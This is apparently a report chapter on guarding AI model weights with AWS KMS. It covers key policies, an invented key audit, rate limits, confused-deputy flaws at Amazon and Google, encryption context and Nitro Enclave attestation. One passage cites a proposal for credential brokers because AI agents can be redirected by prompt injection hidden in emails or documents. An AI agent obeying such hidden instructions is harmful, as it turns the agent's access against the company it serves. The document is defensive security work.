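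Permission to re-encrypt can amount to permission to decrypt. The ReEncrypt operation unwraps a data key inside KMS and wraps it again under a different root key. Someone allowed to re-encrypt a data key from the developer's root key to a root key they control can then decrypt it with their own key. A policy meant to prevent decryption therefore has to withhold ReEncrypt as well as Decrypt.

### The right to change the rules

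The AWS console creates a key policy that separates key administrators, who can edit the policy and disable or delete the key, from key users, who can encrypt and decrypt with it. But AWS warns that administrators can give themselves permission to use the key by editing the policy or creating a grant. If any policy allows access to keys based on their tags (labels), people who can change a key's tags can also change who has access to it.

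People who control identities may also be able to have the key used. If the key policy includes the account-root statement, anyone who can write IAM policies can give a role permission to decrypt. Without that statement, they may still be able to change who can take on a role that the key policy names. A cluster administrator who can start a program under the model server's identity can have the key used without changing any rule about it.

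A developer can go further and write a policy that denies everyone the right to change it. Trail of Bits describes this option but notes that it makes updates and bug fixes difficult. The policy isn't quite permanent, because the key's owner can ask AWS Support to restore the default, and Trail of Bits does not know how AWS checks such requests.

### An insecure policy and its repair

Trail of Bits published an example key policy, written for an enclave, that looks strict but probably isn't. It contains two statements.

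| Who | What they may do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The whole AWS account | Every KMS operation | None |
| The enclave's role | Decrypt, and generate data keys and key pairs | The request must include proof that it comes from an enclave running one particular version of the code |

The first statement lets the account's root user use the key, along with any role in the account whose IAM policy allows it. Those roles don't have to meet the enclave condition in the second statement, because KMS needs only one rule to allow a request.

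The mistake could even let the enclave's own server avoid the condition. An engineer who thinks both kinds of policy are necessary might also add an IAM policy that lets the enclave's role decrypt. Any program on the server with the role's credentials could then request a decryption without proving anything about its code.

Trail of Bits suggests either naming a specific user or role in the first statement instead of the account, or adding a statement that denies access to everyone except the root user. The first repair is simpler, but it should also shorten the list of operations, because Trail of Bits recommends elsewhere that whoever manages a key should not be able to decrypt with it. The repaired policy might look like this.

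| Who | What they may do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| One key administrator role | View the key, edit its policy, disable it and schedule its deletion | The person must have logged in with a second factor |
| The enclave's role | Decrypt, and generate data keys and key pairs | As before |

In the second repair, the denial has to make an exception for the enclave's role. A denial overrides every permission, so one that covers everyone but the root user also blocks the enclave.

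A developer who is afraid of losing control of the key could keep the account-root statement but limit it to operations such as viewing the key's settings and disabling it. IAM policies can grant only the permissions in that statement, so they could not allow decryption. But if the statement also permits editing the key policy, anyone granted that permission could add decryption back.

### An audit of an invented key

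The developer, roles and key in this example are invented. The developer encrypts a model's checkpoints under one root key, which an engineer created in the web console and later shared with an outside company that evaluates models. The key policy has five lines.

| Line | Principal named | What the line allows | Who it admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer's AWS account | Every KMS operation | The root user, and any role whose IAM policy allows it |
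| 2 | KeyAdmin role | Edit the policy, create grants, disable or delete the key | Two security engineers |
| 3 | ModelServer and CheckpointWriter roles | Encrypt, decrypt, re-encrypt, generate data keys | The servers that run the model, and the job that saves checkpoints |
| 4 | The same two roles | Have grants created for AWS services | AWS services that store data for those roles |
| 5 | The evaluator's AWS account | Decrypt | Any role that the evaluator's administrators choose |

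The list of who can decrypt is much longer than the two developer roles and one outside company named in lines 3 and 5, the only lines that mention decryption. The auditor finds the rest by reading the account's IAM policies, listing the key's grants and asking the evaluator which of its roles have permission.

| Who can decrypt | How | Needs to change something first? |
|---|---|---|
| ModelServer | Line 3 | No |
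| CheckpointWriter | Line 3 | No |
| The account's root user | Line 1 | No |
| PlatformAdmin, a role that 12 engineers share | Line 1, and an IAM policy that allows everything | No |
| BackupJob | Line 1, and an IAM policy that allows decryption with all keys | No |
| DataMigration | A grant that nobody revoked after a project last year | No |
| Two of the evaluator's roles | Line 5, and the evaluator's own IAM policies | No |
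| Amazon's disk service, for disks it attaches | Line 4, through grants | No |
| KeyAdmin | Line 2 | Yes, the key policy or a grant |
| IdentityAdmin, which writes IAM policies | Line 1 | Yes, an IAM policy |
| The deployment system | It can start a server with the ModelServer role | Yes, it has to start a server |
| The evaluator's administrators | Line 5 | Yes, an IAM policy in their own account |

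Nine principals can decrypt immediately, and four more can after one step. BackupJob probably got its permission because it copies files, and it needs to use the root key to copy those that S3 encrypts with it. DataMigration is the hardest to find because it appears in neither the key policy nor any IAM policy.

Several of these problems are easy to fix. The developer can remove decryption from line 1, delete line 4, and revoke the old grant along with any that AWS services still have. CheckpointWriter needs only permission to generate data keys. It would have access to the data keys for new checkpoints while saving them, but it couldn't decrypt earlier checkpoints. ModelServer needs only Decrypt. Line 5 can name one of the evaluator's roles instead of its whole account.

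This leaves two principals that can decrypt immediately, ModelServer and the evaluator's one role. The number that can decrypt after one step rises from four to six, because the root user and PlatformAdmin still control the account's identities and could let themselves assume the ModelServer role. Anyone with full control of an account can eventually become any role in it. But the developer now has fewer credentials that would let a thief decrypt the weights without another step, and most people who could still get access would first have to make a rare change that leaves a record.

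### People, credentials and networks

Separating administrators from users is worthwhile even though administrators can undo it, because a thief with an administrator's credential has to change a policy or create a grant before decrypting anything. Trail of Bits also recommends requiring multi-factor authentication for critical operations such as deleting a key, and the policy can require that the login was recent. This is practical for people who change a key's settings a few times a year, but not for servers that have to start on their own.

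AWS advises customers to use IAM roles, which supply temporary credentials, instead of IAM users with long-term ones. Temporary credentials don't stop a thief who uses them before they expire, as happened at Capital One.

A key policy can also restrict where requests come from, for example to the developer's own private network at AWS. The intruders at Capital One and Hugging Face used cloud credentials from outside addresses, and a rule like this on a root key would block direct decryption requests from such addresses. It is one of the better protections against copied credentials, but it does not stop an intruder who sends the request from the compromised server itself.

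According to AWS, network conditions can also block AWS services that use the key for a customer, because those services may not meet the conditions. This is another reason to encrypt checkpoints before uploading them, since the model server then contacts KMS itself. An example in AWS's documentation blocks two ranges of addresses and allows all others, but a checkpoint key should allow only listed addresses and block all others.

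### One restart and one theft

AWS limits how many requests each account can make per second. Suppose a developer splits a checkpoint into 2,000 files, each with its own data key, and runs the model on 500 servers. If every server unwraps every data key, restarting all of them takes 2,000 × 500 = 1,000,000 unwrap calls. A thief needs to unwrap each data key only once, which takes 2,000 calls, or 0.2 percent as many.

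AWS's *Request quotas* lists default limits on operations with symmetric root keys: 100,000 a second in three large regions, 20,000 in six others and 10,000 elsewhere. AWS doubled these limits in July 2024 (AWS 2024). If the developer keeps its root keys in its own HSMs through AWS CloudHSM, a fixed limit of 1,800 a second also applies. At these limits, the two jobs would take the following times.

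| Calls allowed per second | Restart of 500 servers | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 20,000 | 50 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 10,000 | 1 minute 40 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,800 | About 9 minutes | 1.1 seconds |

Network delays would make real requests take somewhat longer. With *k* data keys, *n* servers and a limit of *r* calls a second, the restart takes *nk*/*r* seconds and the theft takes *k*/*r*. The theft is therefore *n* times faster, here 500 times, whatever the limit. Splitting the checkpoint into more files slows both by the same factor.

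A customer can ask AWS for a lower limit. If the developer accepted an hour-long restart, it could set the limit at about 278 calls a second, and the theft would take about seven seconds. Making the theft take an hour would require a limit of about one call every two seconds, and the restart would then take nearly three weeks.

A separate limit for each server wouldn't help much either, since a server needs all 2,000 data keys to load the model, the same number a thief needs. Such a limit could stop a server that has already loaded the model from unwrapping the keys again the same day, but AWS applies its limits to whole accounts.

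Alarms based on request rates have the same weakness. AWS lets customers set an alarm for when their requests reach a chosen percentage of the limit. In a region that allows 100,000 calls a second, a theft spread over one second uses 2 percent of the limit, while a restart can use all of it. An alarm that restarts don't trigger will therefore also miss the theft.

Requests from another AWS account count toward that account's limit, not the key owner's. In the invented example, a thief using the evaluator's role wouldn't change the developer's request rate.

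The developer could instead have one service unwrap the 2,000 data keys and pass them to the 500 servers. A full restart would then take only 2,000 calls, so a second set of 2,000 would stand out. But anyone who broke into that service would get every data key, so it would need much stronger protection than an ordinary server.

### Key-use logs

According to AWS's *Amazon KMS concepts*, CloudTrail records the use and management of keys, including use by AWS services on the customer's behalf. Even if each record arrived immediately, a thief could obtain all 2,000 data keys before anyone read the first record.

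The log is more useful for catching preparations for a theft. A developer seldom edits a checkpoint key's policy, creates a grant for a new role or gives another account access. An alert on these events will rarely be false, so staff are more likely to take it seriously. It would help against someone using the KeyAdmin or IdentityAdmin role in the audit, who would have to change something first. A thief with ModelServer's credential wouldn't need to change anything, so wouldn't trigger the alert.

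Logs also help with the audit by showing which principals have used a key. Permissions that nobody has used for months are good candidates for removal. Some uses are rare but essential, such as restoring a backup after a disaster, so the developer should check with a role's owner before removing its access.

### Disabling, rotating and deleting the key

A developer who suspects a theft can disable the root key. According to AWS's *Enable and disable keys*, the key becomes unusable almost immediately, and the developer can enable it again later. Disabling the key is broader than revoking one credential or grant because it blocks everyone, including principals the developer hasn't found yet. Changes usually take a few seconds to spread through the service, though grant changes occasionally take several minutes, so a quick thief could finish before the developer's change takes effect.

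Disabling the root key does not affect data keys that KMS has already released. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of an encrypted disk attached to a server. The disk's data key stays in the server's hardware while the disk is attached, so the server can still read and write after the root key becomes unusable. If somebody detaches the disk, they cannot reattach it, because AWS would need KMS to unwrap the data key again.

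A thief who has saved the encrypted file *C* and the data key *D* doesn't need that second step, and KMS cannot revoke *D*.

Rotating the root key achieves even less. KMS creates new key material for future wrapping but keeps the old material so that customers can still read their data. AWS says it keeps every earlier version until the customer deletes the key, and automatically chooses the right one for each decryption. A thief with a working credential can therefore still have every old data key unwrapped after a rotation. AWS concludes that rotation adds no security benefit and recommends it only for customers whose rules require it.

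Moving the wrapped data keys to a completely new root key is better, if the developer also disables the old one. The thief can then no longer unwrap copies taken earlier, but any data keys already unwrapped still work. The move doesn't change the data keys, so the developer must also re-encrypt any file whose data key has leaked.

Deleting the root key is permanent, and AWS advises customers to check that no disks or disk backups depend on a key before deleting it, even if no one has used it for a long time. Disabling the key stops a thief from using it for as long as it stays disabled, and the developer can re-enable it if disabling it was a mistake.

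Disabling the key also doesn't stop the servers already running the model, which have the weights in memory and can keep serving customers. The developer only loses the ability to start new servers. If the alarm is false, an hour without restarts may do little harm, provided that demand doesn't surge and few servers crash in that time. If the alarm is real, the developer may still protect the checkpoints whose data keys the thief hasn't requested.

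## The confused deputy: services that decrypt for others

An audit of a root key lists the principals that can decrypt with it. Some are programs, such as backup services and file converters, that work for other people who are not on the list. A user who can get such a program to decrypt a file that the user has no right to open doesn't need to steal a credential or change a policy. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, where the deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of a caller who lacks it.

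### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which the operating system designer Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare kept its compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Engineers later made it collect statistics on how people used the programming language and write them to a file in SYSX, so they gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

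The company's billing records were in SYSX too. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the destination for its debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked whether the compiler could write there. It could, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

A stricter check of the compiler's rights would still have allowed the request, because the compiler needed its permission to write the statistics. The operating system had no way to detect that the user had chosen the file for this request, and that the request should therefore have depended on the user's rights.

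Hardy finds fault with several checks that the compiler could have made itself. Refusing to write to other directories would have stopped users from doing something useful. The programmers could not have excluded SYSX because the name did not exist when they wrote that part of the compiler, and some users had legitimate access to the directory. Excluding the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Hardy says the debugging code was correct when written and became wrong when the compiler got its extra permission. To notice this, someone would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file.

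The same problem can arise wherever a program has authority that its callers lack, a caller chooses what the program acts on, and nobody checks the caller's right to that target. With a key service, the program is anything with permission to decrypt, and the target is usually a file. KMS checks the program's permissions, so the HSM correctly unwraps the data key even when the program will give the result to the wrong person.

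### Whose permission KMS checks

S3 avoids this problem in server-side encryption because KMS checks whether the role that requested the file may use the root key. AWS's *Forward access sessions* (2025) explains that S3 sends KMS a request that combines the caller's identity with its own. If the caller lacks permission to use the key, the request fails, whatever access S3 has.

Network restrictions on a root key can block AWS services, partly because S3's request to KMS does not carry the details of the developer's private network, even if the program contacted S3 through it. The key policy therefore needs an exception for requests that come through AWS services. A thief outside the network could use this exception by asking S3 for the file with a copied credential. The developer should put the same network restriction on the storage folder, so that S3 rejects the thief's request before contacting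 KMS.

Some jobs, such as delivering logs, have no caller whose identity a service could pass on. For these, an AWS service may use its own identity, called a service principal. According to AWS's *The confused deputy problem*, a policy that admits a service principal authorizes only the service, not the person who configured it. If a storage folder accepts logs from CloudTrail without further conditions, a stranger who knows the folder's name can set up CloudTrail in their own account to write there.

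Suppose a hospital and a games company use the same backup service, and the policy on the hospital's root key lets the service principal decrypt. Someone at the games company asks the service to restore a backup but gives the identifier of a hospital backup. The service calls KMS under its own identity, the hospital's policy allows the request, and an HSM unwraps the data key. Unless the service checks who owns the backup, the games company gets the hospital's records.

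### Source conditions

To prevent this, AWS attaches information to service principals' requests about the account and resource for which the service is acting. A key policy can require particular values, and AWS calls these conditions aws:SourceAccount and aws:SourceArn. (An ARN is the full identifier of an AWS resource.)

AWS's *Cross-service confused deputy prevention* shows how a customer of AWS Backup can use them. The customer adds a statement to the key policy that denies the backup storage service permission to decrypt, generate data keys, or retire grants unless the request comes from the customer's own account and backup vaults. In the hospital example, the service's request would carry the games company's account number, so KMS would refuse it even if the backup service had failed to check who owned the backup.

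The sample statement is slightly looser than AWS's description, which says it limits the service to vaults in one account and one region. AWS applies a statement with several conditions only if all of them are met, so this denial takes effect only if both the account and the vault are wrong. A request from the right account for a vault in another region would not be denied. Other customers' requests fail both tests, so the sample still prevents the confused deputy problem. A developer can add the regional limit by writing two separate denials.

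KMS cannot verify whom the service is acting for, so it has to rely on what the service reports. The condition is still useful as a second check, because a mistake in handling a customer's request won't necessarily affect the account number the service sends to KMS.

Some AWS services do not support these conditions. Audit Manager, which collects evidence that a company complies with security standards, can use a root key that the customer supplies, but AWS's *Cross-service confused deputy prevention* for that service says that customers cannot use either source condition in the key's policy. The guide still included this limitation in March 2026. AWS stopped letting customers set up Audit Manager in new accounts on 30 April, though it says existing customers can continue to use it. The service is now in maintenance mode, so AWS seems unlikely to add the missing support.

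Because of the gap, customers can't add this check themselves, but that doesn't mean one customer can read another's audit data. AWS lists Audit Manager among the services that can pass on a caller's identity, and describes source conditions as an extra layer on top of other mechanisms that vary by service. A developer who uses Audit Manager should give it its own root key, never the one that protects checkpoints.

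Source conditions also don't protect programs that customers write themselves. According to AWS, the source account is available only when an AWS service principal makes the call directly.

### Confirmed flaws at Amazon and Google

*A confused deputy vulnerability in AWS AppSync* (Datadog Security Labs, 2022) describes a flaw that let researchers use AppSync, an AWS service, to access resources in other AWS accounts. Developers use AppSync to build interfaces that give programs access to their data. A developer creates a role with the necessary permissions and lets AppSync use it. When a customer named a role, AppSync was supposed to check that it belonged to that customer's account.

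Datadog found that a request with unusual capitalization got past AppSync's check, and AppSync still acted on it. An attacker could then have AppSync take on a role in another company's account and use whatever that role could reach. The attacker needed the role's identifier, which people do not usually keep secret. If the role could decrypt with a root key, AppSync would presumably have decrypted data for the attacker.

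Datadog reported the flaw on 1 September 2022. AWS reproduced it the next day and had fixed it by 6 September. AWS (2022) said that its logs, which it checked back to the launch of AppSync, showed activity only between accounts that the researcher owned. AWS was well placed to check this, but a victim would have had difficulty because the caller in the victim's own log was AppSync, which also made the legitimate requests.

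The role in Datadog's example let AppSync assume it without a source condition. A condition naming the owner's account would probably have blocked the attack, if AppSync had reported the attacker's account correctly.

Google fixed a similar flaw in June 2026 in Apigee, which companies use to manage their APIs. *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Apigee Cross-Tenant Data Exfiltration via Confused Deputy*, by the security company Tenable, explains that Apigee's analytics service read a table in each customer's area using its own credentials, which also gave it access to other customers' storage. An attacker could replace their table with a reference to someone else's file, and the service would return that file's contents to the attacker as if they were statistics. According to Tenable, the exposed files could include credentials.

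Tenable reported the flaw on 4 June. According to Google's vulnerability record, reproduced in Lutra Security's *Cross-Tenant Data Exfiltration in Apigee via BigQuery Confused Deputy* (2026), Google patched it on 12 June and customers had to do nothing. The record gives it a score of 5.9 out of 10, partly because the attack was complex and needed a highly privileged account. Neither source reports that anyone used it against a real customer. The fix added strict validation to the analytics queries. Tenable doesn't say whether Google also reduced what the analytics service could read, so a later mistake in the validation might expose the same files.

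A third report is closer to the problem of model weights but much less reliable. mdpsec's *Cross-Tenant KMS Decryption Oracle Recovers Any Customer's Production Secrets* (2026) describes a flaw at an unnamed business software company, which has not publicly confirmed it. The researcher says the company encrypted every customer's secrets under one root key in AWS KMS and accidentally let ordinary customers use its internal decryption service, so one customer could submit another's encrypted password and receive the plaintext. KMS logged each request under the company's own identity. An attacker would first have needed the encrypted secret, for example from a leaked backup.

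### A conversion service for checkpoints

A developer can easily build its own confused deputy. Suppose it keeps 40 checkpoints under one root key, five for each of eight teams, and lets each of its 60 engineers read only their own team's five. To run a model on cheaper hardware, engineers use a conversion service that rewrites the weights with less precise numbers. Because all the teams use this service, its role, Converter, can read every checkpoint and have any data key unwrapped. To start a job, an engineer logs in and submits two file paths, one for the original checkpoint and one for the result.

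An engineer on the speech team submits the path of an unreleased model that belongs to the research team and asks for the result to be saved in the speech team's folder.

1. The service checks the login and finds that the engineer works for the company.
2. The storage service checks that Converter may read the research team's file, and supplies the encrypted checkpoint and the wrapped data key.
3. KMS checks that Converter may use the root key, and an HSM unwraps the data key.
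4. The conversion service decrypts and converts the weights, then saves the result in the speech team's folder, where the engineer has every right to open it.

The converted model may be slightly less accurate, but it works. An audit of the root key would list one principal, Converter, even though any of the 60 engineers, or anyone who steals one engineer's login, can get all 40 checkpoints. The KMS log would show Converter unwrapping a data key, as it does for every job.

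The output path is dangerous too. If an engineer sets it to another team's checkpoint, the service overwrites that checkpoint, much as Tymshare's compiler overwrote the billing records.

The simplest remedy is for the conversion service to check that the engineer is allowed to read the original file and write to the output path. The developer should add this check, which would stop the speech engineer. But the service then needs its own copy of the storage rules, and someone has to keep that copy correct as teams and folders change. AppSync had such a check, and one oddly written request bypassed it. A developer with valuable weights should also want a protection that still works when the check fails.

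### Passing on the engineer's identity

Like S3, the conversion service could use the requesting engineer's identity to read and decrypt the checkpoint. The speech engineer's request would then fail at both the storage service and KMS.

Only AWS's own services can use forward access sessions, so the developer would need another way to do this. AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions* describes how a customer's application can attach a user's identity to its temporary credentials so that AWS services can take the user into account. The developer would have to confirm that the storage service and KMS use that identity to decide whether to refuse a request. If the policies still allow Converter to read and decrypt everything, attaching the engineer's identity may improve the logs without restricting access.

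If it works, the developer can remove Converter's own permission to decrypt. Someone who breaks into Converter can then get only the checkpoints available to engineers who use it while the intruder is there.

The disadvantage is that all 60 engineers need permission to decrypt their team's checkpoints. A thief with an engineer's credential could then call KMS directly, bypassing the conversion service. The developer may also have built the service so that engineers could start conversions without handling the weights, in which case they have no permission to pass on.

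Passing on the caller's identity can create another problem, because the caller may not have chosen the target. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Cloud Monitoring Cross-Tenant BigQuery Leak with Custom Dashboard* describes monitoring dashboards that ran database queries with the permissions of whoever opened them. An attacker could put a query in a dashboard and wait for someone with access to the data to open it. The conversion service would have the same weakness if engineers could share prepared jobs. A member of the research team might start a job written by a speech engineer without noticing where it sent the result.

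Hardy recognized in 1988 that a program given all of a user's authority can misuse all of it, which is how a Trojan horse (a harmful program disguised as a useful one) works.

### Capabilities

Hardy's answer was the capability, a reference to a file that also carries permission to use it. Tymshare would have given the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each user would have supplied another for their debugging output. A user could not have supplied a capability for the billing file without already having access to it. The compiler would not have needed general permission to write in SYSX, and nobody would have had to check file names.

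Tymshare first tried letting the compiler state whether it was using its own authority or the user's when it opened a file. This would have protected the billing records, but some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority, and the company had to control access to more than files. Hardy became convinced that an operating system had to be built on capabilities. He reports that such systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with conventional access lists and performed very well, though his company was selling one, KeyKOS.

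The engineer would give the conversion service permission to use one checkpoint instead of a path, and the service would have no other access. A developer can come fairly close to this with KMS grants. A small separate program, often called a broker, checks whether the engineer may convert the checkpoint. It then creates a grant that lets Converter decrypt that checkpoint's data key, and revokes the grant when the job ends. The grant identifies the checkpoint through its encryption context, a set of labels bound to the wrapped key. This also works for engineers who may start conversions but not read the weights.

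A grant isn't quite a capability, because KMS gives the permission to Converter rather than to a particular job. If three jobs are running, Converter can decrypt three checkpoints, and the engineer who started one job might get it to decrypt either of the others. Access to three checkpoints is still much better than access to 40. The broker also needs strong protection, because a program that can create grants may be able to give itself permission to decrypt. But the broker is small and has one task, so it is easier to review than Converter.

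Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* proposes a similar broker for AI agents with access to a company's systems. He argues that agents are particularly easy to confuse because instructions hidden in an email or document can redirect them, a technique called prompt injection. In his design, one component decides whether to allow a request and another issues a temporary credential for that task, such as one that works for 60 seconds and can only read monitoring data. For model weights, the credential's narrow scope is more useful than its short lifetime because it limits the agent to one checkpoint even if an attacker controls its instructions.

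### Encryption context

When customers encrypt something with a symmetric root key in AWS KMS, they can add an encryption context, which is a set of names and values such as "team: research". KMS includes the context in the calculation of the authentication tag. Wrapping a data key *D* under a root key *K* with context *A* gives *E* = Encrypt(*K*, *D*, *A*), and Decrypt(*K*, *E*, *A′*) returns *D* only if *A′* is the same as *A*. Otherwise KMS returns an error.

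According to AWS's *Encryption context*, the labels are not secret. They appear unencrypted in CloudTrail, and AWS suggests storing part of them beside the encrypted data so that programs can supply them again. Knowing the right label therefore doesn't establish who is making the request.

Encryption context therefore keeps the conversion service from being a confused deputy only if the service derives the label from the engineer's login. Suppose the developer wrapped each data key using the name of the team that owns the checkpoint as the encryption context. The speech engineer again submits the path of the research team's model.

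| Where the conversion service gets the team name | Label it sends to KMS | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer types it into the request | Research | KMS unwraps the data key |
| The service reads it from the file path, or from a label stored beside the file | Research | KMS unwraps the data key |
| The service looks up the logged-in engineer in the staff directory | Speech | KMS refuses |

Using the path is an easy mistake to make, because AWS gives a file path as an example of encryption context. In that example, the context detects tampering. If someone renames or moves an encrypted file, its path no longer matches and decryption fails. This check doesn't stop the speech engineer, who moves nothing and supplies the true path of the research team's checkpoint. The service then turns that path into the encryption context that KMS needs.

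When the label comes from the login, the engineer can't influence it by changing the request. KMS compares the labels separately, so the protection works even if the service's check on file paths has a mistake. The unnamed company in mdpsec's report could have protected its customers the same way, by labelling each secret with a customer's identifier and taking the identifier from the customer's login at decryption. If the company had let customers type in the identifier, an attacker could have typed someone else's.

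AWS applies the same principle to companies that work in their customers' AWS accounts. In its example, a monitoring company called Example Corp takes on a role in each customer's account. A dishonest customer could give Example Corp the name of another customer's role and receive that customer's data. To prevent this, Example Corp assigns each customer a unique external ID and sends the requesting customer's ID whenever it takes on a role. Each customer's role accepts only that customer's ID. AWS says Example Corp must choose the IDs itself, because the protection fails if customers can control which one it sends.

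If a developer shares checkpoints with an outside evaluator and its key policy names the evaluator's role directly, another of the evaluator's clients might get the evaluator's systems to decrypt the developer's checkpoints. The developer should prevent this, for example by creating a role in its own account, giving only that role permission to decrypt, and requiring the evaluator to supply an external ID when it assumes the role.

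Encryption context does not stop an intruder who controls the conversion service, because Converter still has permission to decrypt all 40 checkpoints and the intruder can send any label. An article from the RSA Conference, a security industry event, says more generally that context adds to access controls but does not replace them. The developer can combine the two by running a separate copy of the service for each team, each with its own role. The key policy would let the speech team's role decrypt only when the request carries the label "team: speech". An intruder who took over that copy could then decrypt only the speech team's five checkpoints. If a checkpoint moved to another team, the developer would have to rewrap its data key with the new label.

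## AWS Nitro Enclaves: releasing keys only to known code

An intruder who takes over a conversion service gets its permission to decrypt, because KMS normally checks which principal sent a request, not which program. Hurst proposed that key services also require evidence of which program is running. AWS KMS can do this through attestation. The caller supplies a signed statement of the code it is running, and the key policy specifies which code may have the key.

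On AWS, that code can run in a Nitro Enclave. AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* describes an enclave as a heavily restricted virtual machine that a customer creates from part of a rented server, called the parent instance. The hypervisor (the software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones) gives the enclave some of the parent's processors and memory and prevents the parent from accessing them. Even an administrator of the parent cannot log in to the enclave or read its data. An enclave has no permanent storage and no network connection of its own, only a local channel to the parent, so its requests to KMS must pass through the parent, which an intruder may control.

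### How an enclave gets a data key

Attestation depends on a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the enclave's software. AWS uses SHA-384, which produces a 384-bit number that changes unpredictably if even one byte of the software changes. The developer obtains the measurement *m* when building the enclave's image (the files it starts from) and writes *m* into the key policy as a condition for decryption.

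Loading a checkpoint then works as follows, where *K* is again the root key, *D* is the data key and *E* is the wrapped data key.

1. The parent instance starts the enclave, and the hypervisor measures the image.
2. The program in the enclave creates a temporary pair of keys and keeps the private one in its memory. It obtains an attestation document that contains the measurement, the public key *p* and the time, with a signature from AWS's Nitro system.
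3. The program sends *E* and the document to KMS, together with the credential of its role.
4. KMS checks the credential, the document's signature and its age, and compares the measurement with *m*.
5. If everything matches, an HSM unwraps *E* with *K*. KMS encrypts *D* with *p* and returns the result.
6. The enclave recovers *D* with its private key and decrypts the checkpoint in its own memory.

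According to AWS, an ordinary Decrypt call returns the plaintext data key. If the call includes an attestation document, it returns the data key in a form that only the enclave's private key can decrypt. The parent can therefore pass the reply along without learning *D*.

Five KMS operations accept attestation documents, including Decrypt and GenerateDataKey. Trail of Bits points out that Encrypt does not, so an enclave should do its own encryption with a data key.

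### Why a stolen credential fails

If a thief copies the model server's credential, as the Capital One intruder copied the firewall's, and sends *E* to KMS from another computer, KMS refuses to decrypt it, provided the key policy allows decryption only under the attestation condition. AWS's *Amazon KMS condition keys for Amazon Nitro Enclaves* says that a request without a valid attestation document fails the condition.

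The thief can't forge an attestation document without AWS's signing key. Copying a genuine one doesn't help either, because KMS would encrypt the data key with the real enclave's public key, and replacing that public key in the document would invalidate the signature.

A thief could start the developer's own image on an AWS server that the thief controls. The measurement would be correct, and with the stolen credential the enclave might get the data key, but it would keep the key inside. Trail of Bits still recommends preventing this, because someone who controls the parent server can more easily attempt side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as timing. The policy can prevent it by also checking another measurement, which records the parent's role when the enclave starts.

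Attestation would shorten the list in the audit of the invented key. After the repairs, ModelServer and the evaluator's role could decrypt immediately, and six other principals could do so after one change. If the developer requires attestation from both roles, neither holding a role's credentials nor starting a server with the right role is enough to decrypt. The people one step from decrypting are then those who can edit the key policy to remove the condition. They include KeyAdmin, as well as the account's root user and PlatformAdmin, because the account-wide line still allows those two to edit the policy. If the developer removes that right from the line, only KeyAdmin is left.

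The attestation condition has to cover every way of using the key. For the account-wide statement in the default key policy, AWS suggests allowing every operation except Decrypt. This isn't strict enough for a checkpoint, because it still allows ReEncrypt, which doesn't support attestation and can re-encrypt the ciphertext under another key that the caller can decrypt with.

### What an intruder on the parent can still do

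Trail of Bits notes that the enclave still needs a role's credential, because the attestation document doesn't replace AWS's ordinary authorization. The developer can therefore stop an enclave from getting keys by revoking the role's access. But the credential usually reaches the enclave through the parent instance, and an intruder there could supply a different one and direct the enclave to the wrong account or region. Trail of Bits recommends building the expected role into the image and having the enclave check the credential against it.

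KMS rejects attestation documents more than five minutes old. Within that time, an intruder on the parent can reuse a document with any of the five operations and any parameters, because nothing in it ties it to a particular request. The intruder can't read the replies, but can collect genuine ones that the enclave never requested and pass them to it later to confuse it.

An intruder who can also alter traffic is more dangerous, especially if the enclave writes checkpoints as well as reading them. Suppose a developer continues training a model inside an enclave, and the enclave requests a data key from KMS to encrypt the new weights. The enclave's public key isn't secret, so the intruder could use it to encrypt a data key of their own and substitute the result for KMS's reply. The enclave would then encrypt the new weights with a key that the intruder knows.

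According to Trail of Bits, attacks like this are "basically unsolvable" without a secure channel. The enclave should therefore open its own encrypted connection to KMS and trust only Amazon's certificate, which the developer includes in the image. It should also check each reply for the root key's full identifier, which is also built into the image. Otherwise the parent could direct the enclave to an unprotected root key. Encryption context helps prevent the parent from swapping one wrapped data key for another.

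None of these precautions stops someone who can edit the key policy. This is a particular problem when a customer runs the developer's model in its own AWS account. The developer can check which code the enclave runs, but an administrator could change the policy after any check. Trail of Bits knows of no public log of key policies that would let an outsider notice the change. The developer would do better to keep the root key in its own account and grant the customer's enclave access to it.

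### Approving new versions

Developers have to update the software in an enclave, and each new version has a new measurement. Trail of Bits recommends listing the image's measurement in the policy, but also describes the alternative of listing the certificate that the developer uses to sign images.

| Event | Policy lists the image's measurement | Policy lists the signing certificate |
|---|---|---|
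| The developer releases a new version | Someone has to edit the key policy | The new version can get keys as soon as the developer signs it |
| The developer finds a flaw in an old version | Removing its measurement stops it from getting keys | It can still get keys until the developer replaces the certificate |
| An intruder gets a malicious image signed | KMS refuses it | KMS gives it the data key |

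The intruders at Adobe, who could get any file signed, could have done what the last row describes. If a policy accepts any image with the right signature, permission to sign is almost the same as permission to decrypt, even if the signing key is in an HSM.

Listing measurements is safer for valuable weights, but the developer must then edit the key policy at every software update. Each edit will set off any alert on policy changes, and staff may stop taking the alert seriously. A developer can reduce this problem by updating the enclave rarely, which is easier if it contains little software.

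### Weights have to reach a GPU

Large models run on GPUs, but an enclave gets only CPUs and memory from its parent. AWS does not support enclaves at all on some GPU servers, including those with NVIDIA's B200 chips. AWS has published an example that decrypts an open model inside an enclave and runs it there with llama.cpp, which can run models on CPUs. This may be adequate for a small model. To run a large one on the parent's GPUs, the enclave would have to send the parent the plaintext weights, and an intruder there could copy them without a key.

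In September 2025, AWS announced attestation for entire servers, including those with GPUs and AI chips (AWS, 2025). AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* lists servers with AWS's own Trainium chips and NVIDIA servers in the P5 and P6 families, including the B200 type, which can't host enclaves.

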